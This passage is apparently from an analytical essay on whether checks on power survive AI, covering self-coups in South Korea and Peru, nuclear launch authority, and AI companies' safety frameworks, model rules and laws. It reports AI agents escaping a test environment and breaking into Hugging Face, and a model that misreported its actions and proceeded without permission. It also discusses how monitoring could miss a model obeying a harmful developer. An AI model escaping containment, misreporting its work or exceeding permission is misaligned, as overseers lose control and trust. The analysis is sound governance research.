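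### The case against it, and the dispute over open models

The argument is fiercest over open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall a copy, and users can remove its safeguards. A hosted system runs on the company's own computers, so the company can watch for misuse and cut off anyone who seems dangerous. A million people can therefore use a hosted system while only the company holds it. But the company can also cut off a journalist or an opposition party, and a government might order it to. An open copy keeps working on its owner's computer even if the company or the government objects.

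Opponents of restriction doubt that it can last. Toner proposed using the delay before a capability spreads to prepare for it, but thinks falling costs will defeat attempts to prevent the spread altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restriction makes society depend on a few systems, so a failure or a malicious change in one of them does more damage.

According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), the AI scientist Yann LeCun is optimistic partly because he thinks breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If he is right, monopoly is a smaller danger and restriction would help less. The Forethought researchers expect the opposite, because AI that improves itself could let the leader pull away. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse podcast interviews about AI, and found that disputes over existential risk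 come mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, not different values. The disagreement over how long a leader could stay ahead is of this kind, so evidence could in principle settle it.

A restriction that eventually fails can expose people to both dangers in turn. If one company alone has a capability for two years before an open version appears, the public first faces an unopposed controller and then many outside users. The delay is worth having only if people use it to build defences. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* supports restrictions on this basis. It recommends that AI companies keep refusing dangerous requests about biology, but treats the refusals as a delay because open models keep improving.

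For other capabilities the essay leans towards sharing. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, it predicts that AI will favour defenders in cybersecurity, and it argues that journalists and ordinary citizens need strong AI to keep watch on their governments. It therefore favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks over broad ones based on hypothetical dangers. This fits the arithmetic, since s is probably much higher for a software attack that a patch can stop than for a virus. The hard cases are capabilities with both harmful and legitimate uses, such as general scientific research ability. Restrictions that leave ordinary science alone may not stop someone from developing a weapon, and broadening them enough to do so would put most of science under somebody's control.

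Monitoring partly addresses both dangers. If a capability is too dangerous to share, Forethought wants several trusted bodies to receive records of every use. This keeps the number of holders small while letting people outside the company see what the holders do. But those outsiders still can't match the capability, so they can only raise the alarm and hope that somebody acts. They also depend on the company for the records, which a chief executive preparing a coup would have a strong reason to falsify.

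## Whether checks hold when those in charge attack them

A controller who means harm can falsify an inspector's records, ignore a court or send soldiers to close a parliament. Leaders have tried this often enough to provide some evidence on whether checks survive. South Korea's president sent troops to parliament in December 2024 and gave up within about six hours. Peru's president did much the same in 1992 and ruled for another eight years.

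### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol had spent months in conflict with the National Assembly, where his opponents held the majority. At 22:27 on 3 December he went on television and declared martial law. South Korea's constitution allows this only in war or a similar emergency. The cabinet has to discuss the declaration first, and a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can require the president to lift it.

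The cabinet failed as a check. Kim Tong-hyung (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he had announced his decision without inviting discussion. He told nine others too late or not at all. Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* adds that the prime minister and the relevant ministers never signed the declaration, but Yoon went ahead anyway.

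The army then banned all political activity, and police blocked the entrances to the Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed over the fence. The outcome depended on whether at least 151 lawmakers could meet and vote before soldiers stopped them.

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, delayed the helicopters carrying special forces, which needed his permission to cross the city. According to Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, he refused three times, including at 22:46, because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Kim didn't need to recognise a self-coup to do this, because he only had to insist on an explanation.

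Ordinary citizens delayed the troops further. Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* describes people blocking the soldiers' way with their bodies. Some soldiers broke windows and got into the main building, and Yoon told their commanders to break down the door and pull out the people inside. But the soldiers avoided violence, and at 01:02 the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

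The helicopters landed 82 minutes before the vote. Without Colonel Kim's refusals, the troops would have had about two hours and faced fewer lawmakers. The delay may have been decisive, though the soldiers were so reluctant that they might have failed even with the extra time.

Only the Assembly's vote had the legal power to end martial law, but it couldn't force soldiers to leave. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that South Korean President Syngman Rhee ignored a similar vote in 1952. Rhee had lawmakers arrested and got the constitutional amendment he wanted. In 2024 the troops withdrew, and the cabinet lifted martial law at about 04:30. The Assembly's legal power was much the same both times, so that power alone can't explain the different outcomes. ICONnect attributes the difference to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials received the vote.

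Yoon's other orders met resistance too. He wanted the election commission's computer servers because he suspected fraud. The legal director of the military's counterintelligence command and all six of her colleagues objected that seizing them would be illegal. Some soldiers photographed the commission's computer system and confiscated the duty officers' phones, but nobody took the servers. Other soldiers went to a nearby convenience store and ate instant noodles until the Assembly had voted, according to The Korea Times (2024).

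### Impeachment, removal and prison

Removing Yoon took four months and might easily have failed. Most of his party boycotted the first impeachment vote, on 7 December, so it fell short of the 200 members it needed. A week later, 204 voted to impeach him.

The Constitutional Court then needed at least six votes to confirm his removal. It had only eight of its nine judges, and two of them were due to retire on 18 April 2025. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court had to rule while it still had a quorum. It removed Yoon unanimously on 4 April. If the judges had taken two weeks longer, or someone had delayed them, the country might have had no court able to decide the case.

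Yoon had also given his opponents strong personal motives to resist, a clear example of Madison's idea of ambition counteracting ambition. The Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports that his defence minister had ordered the arrest of 14 leading politicians. They included the Assembly's speaker and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, who won the presidency after Yoon's removal.

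The criminal courts acted last, and in February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date for the appeal verdict, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly because Yoon had bypassed the cabinet, so breaking the rule on cabinet discussion contributed to his punishment even though the rule hadn't stopped him on the night. Punishment can't undo a successful self-coup, but it may deter later leaders from attempting one.

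Another case is more worrying. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) covers Yoon's conviction for sending drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, around October 2024. Prosecutors said he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. If they are right, a president risked war with a nuclear-armed neighbour to gain power at home, and no check prevented it. The drones flew in secret, whereas his declaration of martial law, which failed two months later, was public.

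### A medal and an indictment

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became one of the heroes of that night when he told troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. His superior had ordered him to remove lawmakers from the Assembly. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025. In August 2026 a second team of special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection.

The dispute is about timing. According to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, investigators found that an officer at the bridge asked Cho what the mission was at about 01:04, two minutes after the vote, and Cho replied that they had to drag everyone out of the Assembly. About 20 minutes later he told the officer to wait because something seemed wrong. He had also sent another unit, which entered the Assembly's grounds. An earlier team of prosecutors had decided not to charge him, mainly because he eventually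 refused. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports his defence that he thought the operation was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately held back.

If the new prosecutors are right, Cho's refusal didn't make the vote possible, and the vote may have made it easier for him to refuse. An officer who doubts an order risks less by disobeying it once parliament has declared that it must end. Refusal and the legal veto would then depend on each other more than they appear to. Kim Moon-sang's refusals came more than two hours before the vote, so they are better evidence that subordinates can obstruct a leader without such support.

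The prosecution also affects how officers will respond to similar orders in future. *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that five senior commanders were sentenced to between nine and 18 years in prison. Such sentences give officers a reason to refuse immediately, but an officer who has already obeyed for an hour has less reason to stop if stopping won't protect him from punishment. Ha Jong-min (2026), in the Seoul Shinmun, reports concern that soldiers who helped the investigators may now change their accounts or refuse to testify.

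### Peru, 1992

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990, but his party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in the lower house of Congress. On the night of 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Troops moved on the Congress building and the main courthouse, and confined the leaders of both chambers to their homes. Fujimori later dismissed more than a dozen Supreme Court judges.

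Members of Congress tried to use the formal checks on the president. They met elsewhere, declared that Fujimori had forfeited his office and swore in his vice-president, Máximo San Román. But the commanders of the armed forces publicly supported Fujimori, so San Román could not enforce his claim to the presidency. Foreign governments suspended aid, and Fujimori agreed to elect a new assembly that November. His supporters won a majority in it and wrote a constitution that let him run again, and he stayed in power until 2000.

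Fujimori had prepared better than Yoon. He had the army's leaders on his side and took over the places where his opponents might have met. He was also far more popular. Peruvians were suffering from a guerrilla war and had recently lived through hyperinflation, and polls put support for the self-coup at around 80%. Yoon's approval rating had fallen as low as 17%. This makes it hard to tell whether Peru's checks failed because they were badly designed or because most people wanted them gone.

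A later attempt in Peru is a better comparison than South Korea. In December 2022, President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress just before it was due to vote on removing him. The armed forces and the police refused to support him. Congress met within hours and removed him by 101 votes to 6, and police arrested him the same day. Castillo held the same office as Fujimori and made a similar speech, but he didn't have the army's support or much public support.

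### What the record leaves out

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including Yoon's, according to Asia Times. That is more than one every two years. In *Coups and Autocoups*, Zhu singles out post-communist countries, where self-coups have been frequent and successful. Nearly half of coups of all kinds succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Leaders already in office probably succeed more often, since they command the army and police from the start.

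A high success rate among attempts to seize power doesn't necessarily mean that checks are weak. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters mostly act when they expect to win. Suppose 100 leaders want to seize more power than the law allows. Strong checks deter 80 of them from trying, and 15 of the other 20 succeed. The success rate among attempts is 75%, even though the checks stopped 85 of the 100 leaders.

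The record is also misleading in the opposite direction. The Carnegie Mellon researchers exclude power grabs that follow legal procedures, such as Evo Morales's removal of presidential term limits in Bolivia in 2017, which the courts approved. If 20 of the 80 cautious leaders gained power this way, the checks actually held against only 65. Any such list over-represents visible attempts, because a president who slowly replaces the judges is easier to miss than one who sends tanks to parliament. Three months before Yoon declared martial law, he replaced a defence minister who opposed it with one who supported it.

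### Rival armed forces

Rulers can make a coup harder by keeping several armed forces under separate commanders, which political scientists call counterbalancing. For example, a ruler might maintain a presidential guard and a militarised police force alongside the army, so that no general can take over without fighting the other forces.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on security forces in many countries over time and 16 case studies to test whether rulers can prevent coups by counterbalancing the army with rival forces. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who did this. Rival forces might help because plotters find it hard to coordinate with them, or because some soldiers have a reason to fight back. Her evidence favours the second explanation. Members of a presidential guard, for instance, may expect to lose their jobs and privileges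 if the army takes over.

In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin explains that counterbalancing can anger the regular army and provoke new coup attempts. It also makes an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, since there is now a second force to fight the plotters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed. A new guard lowers the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 6%. The yearly chance of a successful coup then falls only from 2% to 1.8%, while the chance of a failed one rises from 2% to 4.2%, and some of the failures become wars. A measure that defeats most coups could therefore still leave a country worse off.

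Counterbalancing also mostly protects rulers, and the question here is how to protect people from them. A presidential guard that would fight a rebellious general may fight just as hard for a president who breaks the law. In January 2025, Yoon used his security forces to resist the officers who came to arrest him. Rival forces can restrain a president only if at least one of them answers to somebody else. American state governors command their own National Guard units, but the president can put those units under federal control. Forethought's proposal that armies buy AI from several suppliers has the same problem if one commander ends up controlling all of it.

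### The president and the nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because one order could kill millions of people before any parliament could meet. In the United States, the president alone can give that order. The president may consult advisers but does not need anyone's consent, including that of Congress, the courts or the defence secretary.

A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase containing the attack options and the means to communicate. To order a launch, the president contacts the military's command centre, chooses an option and reads a code from a card to prove their identity. Officers then send a short encrypted order to the crews. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within about five minutes of that order.

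At this stage, two officers in each underground launch centre must both check that the order is genuine and turn their keys or switches at the same time. The controls are too far apart for one person to operate alone, and a second launch centre normally has to send the same command. These rules protect very well against a deranged officer or an intruder, but not against a deranged president, because the officers check whether the order came from the president, not whether it is wise.

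Presidential control of nuclear weapons grew out of a fear that subordinates would use them on their own. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman took the decision away from the generals by ordering that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. The Cold War added a need for speed, because a missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and detecting it and waking the president take up much of that time.

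Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that he would have questioned an order he thought illegal. Asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know. Military lawyers review the standard attack options in advance, so an officer with a few minutes to decide has little reason to think one of them is illegal. The air force hasn't encouraged doubt either. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know an order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from training and later discharged him.

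The best-known attempt to check a president's control of nuclear weapons was informal. In the weeks before Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about what the isolated president might do. He is said to have told senior officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out any unusual White House order. The evidence for this is limited. Newspapers reported soon after the resignation that Schlesinger had kept a close watch on the chain of command, and he later confirmed that he had taken precautions. But no written order has come to light, and accounts differ on whether he was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons or of troops who might keep Nixon in office. He had no legal power to veto a launch, and Nixon never tested the arrangement.

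A formal check on a president's order to launch nuclear weapons would be possible, at least when nobody has attacked first. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the defence secretary should have to certify that the order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal. But the president can dismiss both officials. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening.

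### What automation would remove

The outcomes seem to depend on much the same conditions.

| | Time to react | Bodies able to act | People who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea, 2024** | About two and a half hours until the vote | The Assembly could end martial law, and a court could remove the president | Soldiers, police, military lawyers and the officer who controlled the airspace |
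| **Peru, 1992** | Very little, because troops moved as Fujimori made his announcement | Congress and the courts had legal powers but nobody to enforce them | The military commanders, who supported Fujimori |
| **American nuclear launch** | Minutes | None with a legal veto | A few officers, trained to act quickly |

A leader with the obedient machine soldiers that Forethought warns about would not have faced resistance from Colonel Kim in the control room or had soldiers eating noodles outside the election commission. Automation would also leave less time to react, since machines could surround a parliament before its members arrived. The Assembly and the court would keep their legal powers, but Peru's Congress also had legal powers in 1992 and was shut down anyway.

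The best reply comes from Forethought, which argues that engineers can train machines, too, to refuse unlawful orders. A machine has no career or family to worry about, and some useful rules are fairly simple. An air traffic system could refuse any military flight that has no stated purpose, as Colonel Kim did, and a robot could refuse to enter the parliament building unless the speaker invited it.

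Harder cases require judgement about facts as well as law. Cho says he believed he was taking part in a drill. A commander could likewise tell a robot that terrorists had seized the parliament, and the robot might have no other source of information. Human soldiers can look at the crowd and read the news on their phones, but a robot could do this only if the people who ordered it wanted it to.

Machines would also tend to refuse all together or not at all. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If 50 copies of the same AI system replace them, and there is a 10% chance that its training makes it refuse this kind of order, the chance of any refusal is only 10%, because either all the copies refuse or none do. Real officers' decisions are not independent, because they watch one another,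 and one refusal may not be enough to stop the plot. But uniformity could also be an advantage. If engineers raised the machines' chance of refusing to 99%, the machines would stop the plot more reliably than most armies could.

Rules built into machines can act as a check only if the person who controls the machines can't change those rules. A president who wants a different army has to replace its officers one by one, which people may notice, but a single update could replace the software on every robot. Keeping a person in charge doesn't solve this by itself. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a system in which the president decides and machines do everything else would satisfy that agreement.

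Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks, which keep a weapon from working without the right code. The locks restrain thieves and disobedient officers, because the crew receives the code only with an authorised order. Engineers could also restrain the president by building a lock that needed a second code from Congress, but the country might then be unable to respond if an attack killed the people who held that code.

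## Whom today's AI safeguards guard against

Companies and governments built the AI safeguards in force at the end of 2026 mainly to stop terrorists, thieves and hackers, and more recently to stop AI systems that act on their own. Few of these safeguards would stop the head of an AI company or a government from doing harm, and that person often controls them. The electronic locks on nuclear weapons have a similar gap, because they restrain almost everyone except the president.

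### Three company frameworks

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the most dangerous abilities a system could have and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A system reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High system, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

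Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Main dangers | Who decides | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The chief executive or a person they choose, though the board can reverse the decision | The same people, by the same procedure |
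| **Anthropic** | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the company's trust |
| **Google DeepMind** | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research or evades control | Internal safety councils | The company |

None of the three treats a seizure of power by the company's own leaders as one of its main dangers. Tracking self-improving AI comes closest to addressing this, because a sudden jump in the AI's ability could give those leaders the decisive advantage Forethought worries about. But the warning would go to the leaders themselves.

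At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for a year at a time and makes the final decisions. The leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board is therefore the only real check on the chief executive in the framework.

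OpenAI's board has tried to remove a chief executive once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. Like Peru's Congress in 1992, the board found too few people willing to enforce its decision. The episode didn't test the board against a leader with harmful aims, and the employees may have been right to support Altman.

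On paper, Anthropic has a more independent arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### Rules that change when they start to matter

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any system that reached the Critical threshold until it had specified good enough safeguards. It also said it expected to update the framework before any system reached that threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was updating the framework because its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging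 Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards.

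Nothing here suggests harmful aims, and revising rules after an accident is sensible. OpenAI's leaders also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at some cost to the business. But a chief executive with harmful aims could rewrite the rules the same way as soon as they became inconvenient.

Competition gives companies another reason to loosen their rules. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more careful than the rival. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy to drop a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the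 least careful ones will set the pace.

That may be true, and the same reasoning leads trustworthy developers to race. For protection against a controller, it matters more that Anthropic could drop the pledge without the agreement of anyone outside the company. Such a pledge shows the public what the present leaders intend but doesn't bind their successors.

### A developer who intends the harm

The gap goes deeper than the lists of dangers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. They sort the risks into four areas:

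- **Misuse:** a user deliberately causes harm with an AI system, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and nobody intends it.

Suppose the head of an AI company orders its best system to help him take over the country, and the system obeys. This case falls outside the four areas of risk that Shah and colleagues describe. It isn't misuse or misalignment, because the developer intends the harm, and it isn't a mistake or a structural risk, because somebody planned it. Shah and colleagues say that their areas don't cover everything, but their plan is built around the developer's intent, so it offers little protection when the developer means harm.

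The paper mentions lasting dictatorship among the structural risks, which it leaves out of scope because such problems usually need new norms or institutions, and an AI developer can't create those by technical means. Like Forethought, it acknowledges that AI could concentrate power in the hands of the people who control it, but it evidently treats this as a danger that others will have to deal with.

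The same assumption affects the monitoring of AI systems. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI now uses software to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and other models to review its reasoning and actions. AI investigators can then read the full record before deciding whether to call a person. The system looks for behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, so it might not raise an alarm if the developers intended a coup and the model obeyed them perfectly.

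### Rules for the models themselves

A model that refuses an order could have the same effect as a soldier who refuses one. Anthropic has gone furthest in asking its models to do this. The constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, includes a few absolute rules. One forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control, even if Anthropic makes the request.

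However, if Anthropic's leaders were guilty of extreme misconduct, Claude should only stop helping them under its constitution, not deceive them, sabotage their work or resist retraining. This limit makes sense because an AI system that resists its developers whenever it distrusts them could be very dangerous if its judgement were wrong. But it also means that leaders could respond to a refusal by training the model not to refuse.

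The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models. In June 2025 the company announced versions of Claude for American security agencies. These models refuse less often when handling classified material.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, prohibited using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that a model should work out what users, developers and OpenAI want and value instead of following instructions literally.

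This should prevent many accidents, but it is less reassuring if OpenAI's leaders want something terrible. Harm minimisation and human agency are good reasons for a model to refuse to help with a coup, but in that case they would conflict with its faithfulness to the people who trained it.

### Whether models would follow the rules

Written rules don't reliably produce the behaviour they describe. OpenAI admitted in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission.

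Those tests concern ordinary users. There is much less evidence on what a model would do if its own developer asked it to help seize power. According to Shah and colleagues, testers usually play a malicious outsider, or train a model to cause harm and see whether the safeguards stop it. To test the rule against power grabs, someone with the developer's full authority would have to ask the model for help, perhaps with a plausible story about an emergency. Even if the model refused every time, that would only show how it behaved before the developer changed it.

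A developer may not need to change the public model. To find out how dangerous a system could be if misused, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may be a separate model. This is good practice, because testing a model that refuses to answer would miss some of its capabilities. But it also means the company may already have a model that rarely refuses harmful requests. Developers also always have their models' weights, and Shah and colleagues point out that someone with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training.

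*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* calls this whole approach "doomed to fail" as a defence against concentrated power. Its author doesn't want an AI version of Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence secrets, because he thinks a machine shouldn't make such decisions in a democracy. He adds that a model in a secure government facility may never learn that its task is part of a power grab, and he expects governments to insist on models that refuse fewer requests in classified work.

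The objection to an AI Snowden doesn't apply to Anthropic's rule, under which Claude should refuse and not leak anything. The point about missing context is much stronger. The head of a company could divide a plot into thousands of ordinary tasks, such as writing software, drafting a legal opinion and planning a delivery, and give each one to a separate copy of the model. A refusal rule should work best against crude requests, so it may still stop an impulsive leader.

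### What the law requires

Laws have an advantage over company rules because a chief executive can't repeal a law alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in several places and finds that they increasingly take the same form. Governments want developers to say which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

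**European Union.** The code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A company has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, have dangerous ones withdrawn and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

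The European Commission's oversight under the AI Act is a real check on the head of an American AI company, who has no authority over the Commission. It is a much weaker check on a government, because the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of AI, so a company can't lawfully avoid the rules just by keeping a system to itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028.

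AI developers still write their own safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explained how its practices met California's law and the EU code, and based it on its existing Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). A chief executive with harmful aims could write a weak framework and follow it fully. But a company that secretly ignores its published rules now breaks the law, which gives prosecutors a reason to investigate and employees a specific violation to report. The fines alone would not deter many people, since California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

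SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a president's dangerous use of AI if the president's lawyers had approved it.

China controls companies more strictly, according to Zhang and colleagues. Providers must register AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers reliability, discrimination and whether a model upholds "core socialist values". In 2025 the government added AI to the dangers in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. These rules would probably be a serious obstacle to a Chinese company chief who wanted to seize power. But they offer no protection against the Chinese government, which could use them to keep AI away from its critics.

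### Employees who report their employers

California's whistleblower protections may do more against a harmful company leader than the reports the leader has to sign. Employees who work on serious safety risks can tell the state's attorney general or the federal government about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and the developer can't punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, and they don't have to share a complaint with an executive accused in it.

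Suppose 20 employees know enough to recognise a plot, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If legal protection doubles each employee's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 88%. But if AI systems take over most of the work and only three employees know enough, that chance is 14% without the protection and 27% with it. The law therefore works best while companies still need many people.

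An employee can also be right about a plot and find nobody willing to act. If the plotter is the president, reporting it to the federal government is dangerous, and a state attorney general has no authority over the army.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot in which they are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes and rules for publishing the results.

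Evaluators who can talk to engineers should have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty than Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who questioned a finished model. However, the pilot is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it or limit what the evaluators see. Removing the evaluators would look suspicious, which offers some protection, but less if a company can plausibly blame a security threat.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, which no court can enforce. An honest auditor could still hinder a chief executive who meant harm. The accord doesn't restrain the president, and Trump said he would choose the person who oversees it.

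Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could spread good practice, but a body that three companies create can probably do little to a company that leaves.

### When the government wants fewer limits

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to restrain a government directly. Its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. It said it did not intend to use it for either barred purpose, but that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate.

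Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The same day, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it included similar limits.

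Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company. Late in the year, a Business Today headline still referred to a "Pentagon blacklist", although Anthropic had expanded an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies.

The dispute supports Davidson's guess that companies would be in a weak position against a government that wanted fewer safeguards. Anthropic could refuse, and the courts gave it some protection, but the government could punish it and turn to another supplier. A limit in one company's contract protects the public only if the other companies insist on the same limit, or if none of them has a model good enough to replace the first company's.

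The department had a serious argument, though. American voters elect the president but not the head of Anthropic. If a company can veto military uses it considers wrong, a company chief with harmful aims can use that veto to weaken the country's defences. It would be better for Congress to set the limits, but the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* notes that American law hasn't caught up with what AI can do in surveillance and automated decisions. Until it does, "any lawful purpose" may allow a great deal.

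### Who is covered

The table shows how far each safeguard would restrain three kinds of people. "Partly" means the safeguard could expose or delay them but probably wouldn't stop someone determined.

| Safeguard | Outsider | Company leader | Government | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Partly, if the board resists | No | OpenAI's leaders, unless the board objects |
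| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Partly, if the board resists | No | Anthropic's board |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Little | No | The company |
| Claude's constitution | Yes | Partly, until the company retrains the model | Partly, but not for specialised models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | Little | Partly | OpenAI |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes | Partly, through fines and withdrawal | No, for military and security uses | EU lawmakers |
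| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | Partly, through reports, whistleblowers and later audits | Little | State legislatures or Congress |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly | Partly, while they have access | No | The company |
| White House accord | Partly | Partly, through the auditor | No | Any signatory, for itself |
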